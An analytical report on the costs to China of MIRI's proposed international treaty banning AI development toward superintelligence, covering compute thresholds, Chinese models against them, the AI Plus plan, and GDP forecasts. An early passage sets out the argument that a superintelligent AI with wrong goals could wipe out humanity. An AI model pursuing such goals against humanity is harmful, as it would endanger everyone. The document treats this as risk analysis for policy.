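# What China would forgo under a worldwide ban on advanced AI development

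## What a worldwide ban would forbid and what China would keep

A worldwide ban on advanced AI development would be a treaty under which all countries stop building AI towards superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) and accept checks that they have stopped. No such treaty exists, and proposals for one depend on the United States and China, whose companies do most of the world's work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. If either country kept going, the other would have little reason to stop. A ban therefore needs China's consent, which depends partly on what China would lose.

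The case for a ban starts from the claim that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argued this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI's behaviour comes from an automated process that nobody can fully understand or steer, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. A system that ended up with the wrong goals and enough ability could wipe out humanity deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Most researchers put the danger far lower, but a large minority take it seriously. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction once AI can outperform humans at everything.

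MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop advanced AI development. In this report, "the ban" means the terms of this treaty, called the MIRI draft from here on. The draft includes specific numbers, so it is possible to examine what China would forgo. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body that inspects sites and updates the limits. Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to any of this.

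### Training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model gets good at predicting text or solving problems. Developers do most of this in pre-training, on trillions of tokens (fragments of words), and then use post-training to make the model follow instructions or reason at length. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write code, is called inference and doesn't change the parameters.

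Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the usual measure of how much training a model has had. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Many Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training text. By the rule of thumb, the model's pre-training took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP.

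### The limits

The MIRI draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model already exists when the agreement takes effect, any further training counts as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP per run. Without that rule, a company could keep training its best existing model.

Runs above 10²² FLOP but below the caps would be monitored. Anyone planning one would have to hand over the code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

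The hardware limit, the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, follows from the same numbers. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running flat out, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners of small clusters could therefore do small-scale work unobserved, but an illegal frontier run on unmonitored chips would be hopelessly slow. Any cluster above the limit would have to sit in a declared site under continuous monitoring, and each country would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate its clusters. The draft names Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 as one of the systems over the limit. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, with inspectors on site. Smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored site, where their owners would use them remotely.

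A chip factory could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each chip from fabrication to installation. The Executive Council could also cap yearly output. China would benefit from a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between member countries, since Washington currently restricts such sales. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would get no such presumption. Each would need consensus on the Council, so the United States could continue to refuse.

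The draft also restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, faster or more efficient AI chips, and better ways of fabricating them. The chip restrictions conflict with China's drive for self-sufficiency, whatever happens to its models. A division of the technical body would decide which research countries may continue under supervision and which they must stop.

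All of these figures are initial proposals. The technical body could propose new ones, and in an emergency its director could tighten the thresholds for thirty days, after which the change would lapse unless both the United States and China approved it.

### Chinese models against the limits

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the cap. R1 is not an outlier. The table lists several Chinese models from 2025, with estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and performance of AI models, alongside two American models.

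| Model (developer) | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | 4.0×10²⁴ | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 4 |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | September 2025 | 4.4×10²⁴ | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8×10²⁴ | 5 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5×10²⁵ | 15 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 66 |
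| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | July 2025 | 5.0×10²⁶ | 500 |

Epoch AI labels the last three figures speculative. They could be off by a good deal without changing the picture.

The cap would limit how much text could be used to train the leading Chinese models of 2026. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, gives 104 billion active parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and 49 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the six-operations rule, K3 would reach the cap after about 1.6 trillion tokens and V4 Pro after about 3.4 trillion. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. Even if it used no more than that for K3, the training run came to nearly ten times the cap. The ban would almost certainly stop anyone from training models like these two again.

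It is harder to say how far these models are from the frontier, because the answer depends on who picks the tests. From 2023 through the end of 2025, every frontier model on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months.

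The disagreement arises mostly because V4 Pro comes closer to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on familiar tests than on unfamiliar ones. In CAISI's results, the two are within a few points of each other on well-known mathematics contests. But V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, and 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles with unpublished questions. Although CAISI is hardly neutral between American and Chinese companies, the eight-month figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish.

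In July, Kimi K3 reopened the argument over the American lead. Axios, in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), reported that K3 had "all but erased" that lead, pointing to its win in a test of front-end coding. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) likewise places K3 very near the frontier on popular benchmarks at its release. But K3's developer, Moonshot, ranked it behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena*. The British and American government institutes also found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Those results are preliminary and cover only one field. Still, K3 seems to repeat the DeepSeek pattern of coming close on popular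 tests and falling further behind on others, so a lag of roughly half a year or somewhat more looks like a safer assumption than parity.

Chinese labs have stayed this close on far less hardware. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes many of them as "compute-poor": in a single year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese labs can compensate by getting more out of each operation. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3*, claims that the new design turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as that of K2, which was only a year old.

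The MIRI draft restricts research as well as compute because gains like that would otherwise seriously weaken the compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for four years under the ban, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach the capability that takes 8×10²⁵ FLOP today, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

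The compute cap would take more from American companies, whose largest training runs exceed it by much more than Chinese companies' do, but the research restrictions would limit the kind of work that has let Chinese companies keep up. A Chinese negotiator would therefore probably have more reason to contest the research article than the thresholds.

Signing would also freeze the gap between Chinese and American models. American models that exist when the agreement takes effect would stay in use, and China could no longer train models to surpass them. A six-month lag is tolerable when the next model is a few months away, but much less so when it has to last twenty years. The ban would also keep the lag from widening, because there would be no new American models. Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. Whether freezing the gap helps or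 hurts China depends on whether Beijing expects to catch up without a ban.

### What stays legal

Inference on existing models would stay legal. Chinese companies, ministries and hospitals could keep running Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and everything older, on as many chips as the monitored sites hold, and could start using them in new places. Many of these models have open weights, so anyone can download them, and the drafters accept that nobody could stop people from using them. The ban would also leave a market for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference and rarely for pre-training large models, so the ban would still allow what those chips are mostly used for.

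Adapting existing models would stay legal within limits. By the six-operations rule, the post-training cap would let a developer train K3 on about 160 billion tokens of new text in one run, about 1% of the amount used to pre-train K2. That would be enough to teach the model a hospital's record system or a few years of new case law, but far too little to rebuild it. Runs up to a tenth of that size would need no permission.

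The draft also permits and encourages research on particular applications that doesn't add to general ability, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, industrial automation and robots for specific tasks. The technical body could authorise runs above the cap for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Much would depend on how the inspectors interpret "specific". A model that controls one kind of welding robot would clearly qualify. One that lets a robot do whatever a factory manager asks starts to look like a general-purpose system, and the draft leaves the technical body to decide where the boundary lies.

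China could keep less in two cases. First, if inspectors can't confirm that a site's chips are doing only permitted work, the chips must be turned off. Second, the drafters say the agreement would have to control inference too if someone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run. They left inference mostly alone because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research by themselves. The models of 2026 are stronger, so that judgement would need to be made again before anyone signed.

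### Counting the cost

The ban would deprive China of the difference in value between advancing AI and frozen AI. Under frozen AI, existing models stay in use and spread, but nobody trains more capable general ones. Benefits that existing models can provide therefore don't count as losses. For example, a hospital that uses DeepSeek-R1 to draft patient notes would still have R1 under the ban, and its doctors would still save time. It would lose only what a 2030 model would have done for it that R1 or K3 can't.

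China's loss in year t is A(t) − F(t), where A(t) is what AI would be worth to China that year if development continued and F(t) is what it would be worth if development were frozen. The total loss is the sum of these differences over all the years the ban lasts. To use invented figures, if AI would add 100 billion yuan in some year with continued development and 70 billion without it, the ban would cost China 30 billion yuan that year.

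F(t) grows as well. A country takes years to adopt a technology in its offices and factories, and China would still have most of that adoption ahead of it when the freeze began, along with the fine-tuning and narrow models that the draft allows. So the yearly loss probably starts small and grows. How large it gets depends on A(t), and nobody knows what AI would be worth in 2045 if development continued. The loss also depends on when the ban is signed, since a later freeze fixes AI at a higher level.

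A(t) should be the value of AI in a world where America's AI advances along with China's, because that is what China gets by refusing the ban. It should also assume that AI development goes well. The chance of catastrophe should be counted on the other side of the comparison, as the risk the ban reduces, and including it in A(t) as well would count it twice. The formula leaves out some losses, such as money already spent on data centres built for training and the burden of foreign inspectors.

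Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades", so China's losses could add up over a long period. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially but might well not be enough. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving the problem of making AI systems safe. Ending the restrictions early while staying in the agreement would require consensus on the Executive Council, so Washington could veto an early restart by China.

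China could leave with 12 months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. During that year the other members may act to prevent the departing country from keeping the capacity to pursue superintelligence. The departing country has to cooperate, which presumably means giving up many of its chips or letting others disable them. If it still pursued superintelligence, the draft would allow members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities concerned. It is doubtful how much of this anyone would try against a nuclear power, but Chinese planners couldn't treat the ban as something to try for a few years and drop if it proved too burdensome.

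## The AI Plus plan

AI Plus, China's main plan for AI, is a plan for using the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 as "opinions", a kind of directive that sets a direction and leaves ministries and provinces to work out the details. The name means AI plus another field, such as industry or health care.

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance and global cooperation. It calls for China to integrate AI deeply into all six by 2027, with "new generation" smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) exceeding 70% penetration by then and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society", a goal with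 no numerical target. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates the work.

The opinions also cover the supply of AI, calling for new model architectures, cheaper training, domestic chips, very large computing clusters and a thriving open-source community. They even encourage universities to give course credit for open-source work. But most of the text concerns farms, factories, shops, schools and government offices.

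### What "penetration" measures

Penetration normally means the share of a group that has or uses something, but the opinions don't specify the group. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025), an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, took the 70% to be the adoption of AI applications across the six fields. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*, a newsletter analysis, took it to be a share of China's population. It could also be a share of devices, in which case ordinary phone replacement would raise the figure whether or not people used the assistants on their new phones.

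Officials' figures from late 2026 show how much depends on the choice. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites NDRC data that put AI penetration in "key industries" above 80%. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) reported that an industry ministry official, speaking the same week, put adoption among larger manufacturers at just over 30%. Both could be true, for instance if the NDRC counts an industry's activities and the ministry counts firms. But the target is a weak test if China has either already passed it or not reached halfway, depending on the agency.

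Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports that China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, up 142% in a year, and an adoption rate of 42.8%. That rate implies a base of about 1.4 billion people, so it is a share of the whole population. As a share of internet users, it would be 54%.

Local governments add to the problem by setting more ambitious targets than the central government. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), the city's AI Plus action plan, sets targets of over 70% penetration by 2026 and over 80% by 2027. Because nobody has defined penetration, officials who have to report it can choose a flattering definition.

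In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the Berlin think tank MERICS, Rebecca Arcesati describes the targets as aspirations that Beijing uses to signal to officials and companies where it wants effort to go. She would rather track output per worker in each industry. That seems right, and it's also the better measure of what China would forgo under a ban, because missing a penetration target is not in itself a loss.

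### The programme in the 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the programme became part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities through 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan.

The provisions that matter most for the ban are in the chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. In the translation by the legal project EUCLERA, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, Beijing promises "feasibility studies" for ultra-large computing clusters, which do not commit anyone to building one. It also promises faster research into efficient training and inference, a stronger open-source ecosystem, and innovation in agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

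That last phrase attracted attention abroad. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, is more cautious. The Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests breadth of use more than human-like ability, and the government's 2026 work report omitted the subject. She concludes that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but has not staked the country's future on it.

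The ban would leave the open-source provisions mostly intact for existing models. Very large clusters could still run those models, under inspection. But the MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient training and, at least beyond small experiments, the search for general AI.

By late 2026 China had more than 30 national pilot bases, where firms can test AI applications before paying for them in full, according to Xinhua. The one at Jinan concentrates on industrial software. Global Times puts the core AI industry at 1.2 trillion yuan (about $180 billion) and shipments of AI phones, computers and other smart devices at over 100 million in the first half of the year. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had over 382 million monthly users and a daily volume of more than 180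 trillion tokens. That daily volume is over ten times the text Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2, and all of it is inference, which the ban would permit.

### The six fields under the ban

The table sorts the programme's goals by whether current models could meet them. The sorting is a judgement, and some entries on the right will move left as models improve.

| Field | Goals that present models can largely meet | Goals that need better models |
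|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Searching literature, building datasets, narrow models for one scientific problem | AI that plans and carries out research across fields |
| Industry | Factory inspection, scheduling, customer service, office work | Agents that run purchasing or production for days unattended |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, assistants, companionship apps | Household robots that can do most chores |
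| Well-being | Tutoring, drafting patient notes, checking medical images | General-purpose robots for care and dangerous jobs |
| Governance | Answering enquiries, processing forms, disaster warnings | Agents trusted to handle cases without an official's review |
| Global cooperation | Sharing existing open models, training, technical standards | A continuing supply of stronger open models |

The line between permitted and banned AI is hardest to draw in science. Arcesati mentions Chinese models that control plasma in fusion experiments and map the universe, which are the kind of specific applications the MIRI draft encourages. A general automated researcher is close to what the draft is meant to prevent, because a system that can do any research can also do AI research.

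Some of the plan's goals would suffer little under a ban, and factory inspection is one example. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) lists it among the things Chinese manufacturers already do with AI. Workers label photographs of parts as sound or defective, and engineers train a vision model on them. A camera then photographs each part on the line, and the model flags suspect parts for a person to check. When the product changes, staff collect new photographs and retrain the model.

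Suppose the model has 300 million parameters and splits each photograph into 1,000 patches, which serve as tokens. These figures are invented but plausible. Training on a million photographs, ten times each, means processing 10 billion patches, which takes about 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOP by the six-operations rule. That is less than a five-hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require permission, and a single H100 could do the training in about five hours.

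The factory could also use an existing language model to write up the faults. It would forgo only the convenience of a future model that recognises a new defect from a written description, without weeks of labelling.

A purchasing agent is a harder case. It must notice that a part is running low, request quotes, compare specifications, place the order, follow up with the supplier and match the invoice. If this takes 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one uncorrected error spoils the order, the chance of completing the order correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%, and at 99.99% to 99%. Small gains in reliability therefore determine whether a firm can leave the agent unsupervised.

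With frozen AI, the firm could have an employee check the work every ten steps. Each block of ten would succeed about 90% of the time, so the employee would check each order ten times and fix about one mistake. This would still save labour, but the firm wanted an agent that could work unattended. Real agents can catch some of their own errors, and post-training within the cap could make them more dependable at one company's procedures. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 44% on the American government's software-moving test suggests that Chinese models still needed to improve considerably in 2026.

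### Diffusion or a race to superintelligence

Many analysts think that China is mainly pursuing diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, while American companies race for superintelligence. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets the Five-Year Plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. If so, China would seem to lose little from the ban, because it could pursue adoption with existing models, which the ban leaves in use.

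Not all Chinese developers share the government's priorities. Costigan notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he hopes to create AGI. Interest in AGI also extends beyond private companies. According to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026), People's Daily chose Zhu Songchun to present AI Plus to the public. Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and is a member of China's top political advisory body.

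A ban that blocks an ambition at DeepSeek is a loss to Beijing only if Beijing shares that ambition. But Ben Murphy, also writing for DigiChina, points out that the Five-Year Plan calls for more corporate participation in national decisions on technology, so the firms with the most to lose from a ban could take part in official discussions about it.

The argument is weaker in assuming that adoption can run on existing models. Beijing increasingly wants agents, which depend heavily on model quality. The government's work report included agents for the first time in 2026, according to Li's *China's digital push accelerates* (2026). The industry ministry's plan for software aims for 100 flagship agent applications by 2028 and AI development platforms at more than 20,000 software companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates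 Integration* (2026).

Better models would also make ordinary adoption cheaper. Global Times names fragmented uses and high deployment costs as obstacles to large-scale adoption. A more capable general model needs less tailoring to each workshop or office, so frontier progress also helps firms with no interest in frontier research. Diffusion therefore depends partly on that research, and a ban would slow it, though by how much is unclear. A freeze might also lead some buyers to adopt sooner, since they would have no reason to wait for next year's model.

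### Hype and overbuilding

How much China would lose also depends on what is holding adoption back. Arcesati doubts that rigid government agencies and state-owned enterprises are ready to reorganise their work around AI. She adds that local governments are joining in despite being short of cash and that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, in the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without considering the power supply or whether anyone needed the computing. Kong and Li also warn of emerging overcapacity. The Five-Year Plan reasserts central control over where data centres are built.

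A smarter model wouldn't bring customers to a data centre that has none or get a ministry to change its procedures. To the extent that these are the obstacles, AI Plus will deliver less than Beijing hopes with or without the ban, so China would lose less from the ban. It would lose more where the obstacle is the cost of tailoring AI to each job. By the industry ministry's figure, well over half of China's larger manufacturers had yet to adopt AI at all in late 2026, and they could start with the models China already has.

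## Forecasts of AI's contribution to Chinese growth

Forecasts of what AI will add to China's economy range from less than 1% to 26% of GDP. Forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do, how fast firms will adopt it and what counts as a gain. They also rarely consider how much of the gain depends on models that nobody has trained yet, though this matters most for assessing a ban.

### PwC's 26%

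The highest figure comes from *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 report by the consulting firm PwC. PwC estimated that AI could make China's GDP up to 26% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, compared with 14% for the whole world.

PwC's technical report *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) explains the method. There was hardly any AI to measure in 2017, so PwC's economists estimated its effect on output per worker using software, databases, computers and machinery as a stand-in. They compared the stock of these per worker with labour productivity between 1997 and 2015. In China, a 1% larger stock went with 0.94% higher productivity, against 0.51% in the United States. They then estimated the amount of AI that firms would buy by 2030, partly from the number of jobs that machines might take over, and multiplied it by the productivity effect.

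Higher productivity supplied 13.3 of the 26.1 points, and better products supplied the other 12.8. PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer scored about 300 uses of AI from 1 to 5 on how far each would personalise a product, improve it or save the customer time. PwC converted the personalisation scores into money using a survey in which consumers said they would pay about 25% extra for a personalised product. For quality, it asked its own economists for the lowest effect they thought reasonable. It then used a model of the world economy to estimate the consequences for prices, trade and new firms. China's gain in the model was especially large partly because its markets started out less competitive, so new firms pushed prices down further.

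The 0.94 is hard to believe. Between 1997 and 2015, China joined the World Trade Organization and vast numbers of people moved from farms to factories. Machinery and output per worker rose sharply together, and a regression can easily attribute the whole increase in output to machinery. PwC did control for education, research spending and each industry's own trend. But its estimate for Chinese manufacturing and construction, where machinery should matter a great deal, was only 0.44 and not statistically significant. PwC's three sensitivity tests varied the pace of adoption, its timing and the value of product quality, but not the 0.94.

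A 26% gain spread over 13 years means 1.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. China's growth has slowed instead. It was 5.0% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2026) projects that it will fall from 4.5% in 2026 to 3.4% in 2030. The IMF has since raised its 2026 forecast to 4.6%, according to *IMF reports China's economy promising* (Robinson, 2026). The slowdown doesn't refute PwC's forecast, because PwC warned that other forces could hide the effect of AI. But if most of the gain was still to come in 2026, AI would have to add about 6 points a year until 2030, which is more than the total growth the IMF expects in any of those years.

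Accenture, another consulting firm, forecast in the same year that AI would lift China's growth rate from 6.3% to 7.9% by 2035, according to M+E Connections' *Accenture: AI to Boost China's Economic Growth Rate*. Accenture added AI to its growth model as a new factor of production, alongside labour and capital. Even the 6.3% it expected without AI now looks far too high.

PwC has become more careful. Its *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) gives that figure for the world in 2035, and Capital Brief's *AI to boost APAC economic output* reports that PwC's less favourable scenarios give 8% or as little as 1%. PwC's methodology, *Value in motion*, describes how staff assigned "T-shirt" sizes to the links between factors such as AI investment and public trust, with each size having twice the effect of the one below. PwC presents the results as scenarios and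 doesn't claim to predict which will happen.

### Newer estimates for China

In October 2023, economists at the American investment bank Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 0.2 percentage points to China's growth rate by 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023). In February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Goldman Sachs' *What advanced AI means for China's economic outlook* raised the forecast boost by 2030 from 0.1 percentage points to between 0.2 and 0.3. The economists now expected AI adoption to exceed 30% by 2030, up from their previous assumption of 10% to 20%.

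The same economists lowered their estimate of the total gain from 9% of GDP to 8% after looking more closely at which jobs Chinese people do. The figure for the United States was 15%. Goldman describes the 8% in one place as a ten-year gain and in another as the effect of full adoption, which it expects within 15 years. The average gain could therefore be from 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points a year. The bank did not include any of this gain in its main growth forecast because it thought the path of AI was too uncertain.

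CICC (2024), a Chinese investment bank, estimates that AI will make China's GDP 9.8% larger in 2035 than in its baseline, which is equivalent to 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year according to the Chinese text of the report. The bank argues that AI improves with scale, which favours large countries, and that China's huge market will help it catch up with the United States and lead in applications.

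Lu Zhe, chief economist at the broker Soochow Securities, puts AI's contribution to China's GDP growth at 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year for 2025 and 2026 in Yicai's *AI Could Add Up to 0.5 Percentage Point to China’s GDP Growth* (2026). His figure is similar to Goldman's but measures something different. It counts investment in AI, the business it brings to suppliers and customers, and exports of AI-related products. One of his methods adjusts AI investment for AI-related imports and gives 0.3 points a year. The other traces purchases between industries and gives about 0.4 for 2025 and 0.4 to 0.5 for 2026. Neither method requires productivity to have risen, so a data centre would raise the figure by the same amount whether or not anyone used it.

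Lu also repeats a claim by "some institutions" that AI could add 3.5 percentage points to China's potential growth rate by 2035. Lu names no source and gives no method, so the claim deserves little weight.

The IMF estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth over the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. The Goldman and CICC estimates for China both fall within that range.

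Official figures for the size of China's AI industry don't measure AI's contribution to economic growth. Officials value the core industry at 1.2 trillion yuan, but this appears to be a measure of sales, which include the cost of everything the industry buys from other businesses. A server that sells for 100 yuan and contains 60 yuan of foreign chips adds at most 40 yuan to China's GDP. The sales figure also misses most of the benefit to users, since a hospital that runs a free DeepSeek model saves its doctors' time without buying anything from DeepSeek. In any case, 1.2 trillion yuan is less than 1% of China's 2025 GDP of about 140 trillion yuan.

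Government researchers have given larger forecasts. Harici's *China bets on AI to drive economic recovery and growth by 2035* quotes Rao Shaoyang of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, as saying that AI could contribute 11 trillion yuan to GDP by 2035, or 4% to 5% of output. Without AI, GDP would not necessarily be lower by that amount, because the people and money involved would have produced something else. Jiang's *Chinese generative AI to account for a third of industry’s economic value* reports that a research unit affiliated with the same ministry expected generative AI to produce 30 trillion yuan of "economic value" by 2035. Economic value has no standard definition, so this figure can't be read as GDP.

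### The task-based method

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, offers a simpler way to estimate the gain in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula is:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The share depends on how much of GDP the tasks account for. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and AI makes it 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. Adding up these savings across all tasks gives the gain in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital doesn't explain.

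For the United States, Acemoglu starts from research finding that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He assumes that automating about 23% of those will be profitable within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI assistants found labour savings of about 27%. Since labour makes up only a little over half the cost of a task, the cost of each task falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. GDP would rise by around 1%, because firms would also invest more.

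Goldman Sachs' estimate of 15% for the United States is about fifteen times as large as Acemoglu's. Much of the difference comes from the share of tasks each expects AI to automate. *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, from Goldman Sachs, assumes that AI could eventually automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies, while Acemoglu counts only tasks that would be profitable to automate within ten years.

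China's mix of jobs reduces the share further. By Goldman's count, farming, manufacturing and construction provide about half of Chinese jobs, compared with 19% of American ones. Finance and professional services, where current AI is most useful, provide less than 3% of jobs in China and 14% in the United States. Goldman earlier estimated that AI could automate 10% to 20% of work in emerging economies. If Acemoglu's 4.6% is reduced by the ratio of that estimate to Goldman's US estimate, China's share is 1.8% to 3.7%, and the gain is about 0.3% to 0.5% over ten years.

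This calculation is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Chinese wages are lower, so replacing an hour of work saves less money, although Chinese models are also cheap to run. Acemoglu's estimates of cost savings come from experiments with writing and customer service, which are weak evidence of what factories would save by using cameras to inspect parts on a production line. Omitting such uses is a serious gap for a country with so many factories.

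Progress in AI would raise both numbers in the formula. Better models could do more tasks, falling prices would make more tasks worth automating, and workers would spend less time checking the results. Because the two numbers are multiplied, modest increases in both can produce a much larger gain. As an invented example, suppose existing models could eventually cut costs by 15% on 4% of tasks, a gain of 0.6%, and later models could cut them by 30% on 12% of tasks, a gain of 3.6%. With only existing models, China would get a sixth of the benefit, and the ban would cost it 3% of GDP.

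Acemoglu's own estimate is closer to the value of AI that stops improving than of AI that keeps improving, because he took its cost savings from experiments with models from about 2022 or earlier. A freeze signed in 2026 would preserve much better models, so his estimate is probably too low even for the AI China would keep.

### If AI automates research

The estimates so far treat AI mainly as a way to make existing work cheaper or existing products better, but it might also take over invention. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) examines whether this could raise world growth about tenfold, to roughly 30% a year.

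Economists often model invention with a formula of this kind:

g = R^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, R is the amount of research, and A is the current level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When people do the research, R can grow only as fast as the supply of scientists, and the rise in A keeps slowing growth. If AI does the research, R depends on the number of chips, and a richer economy can build more chips. If R grows in proportion to A, then g = A^(λ−β), so growth keeps accelerating if λ is larger than β and slows if β is larger.

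Growth could also accelerate sharply if AI and robots replaced nearly all human labour, because an economy could then manufacture its own workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth is plausible with such automation, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

The main objection is that the essential tasks that are hardest to improve can become a bottleneck for everything else, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If AI did 90% of the work of research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times faster, or twice as fast if AI did only half. New drugs would still need trials, and new factories would still take time to build, though perhaps less time in China than elsewhere.

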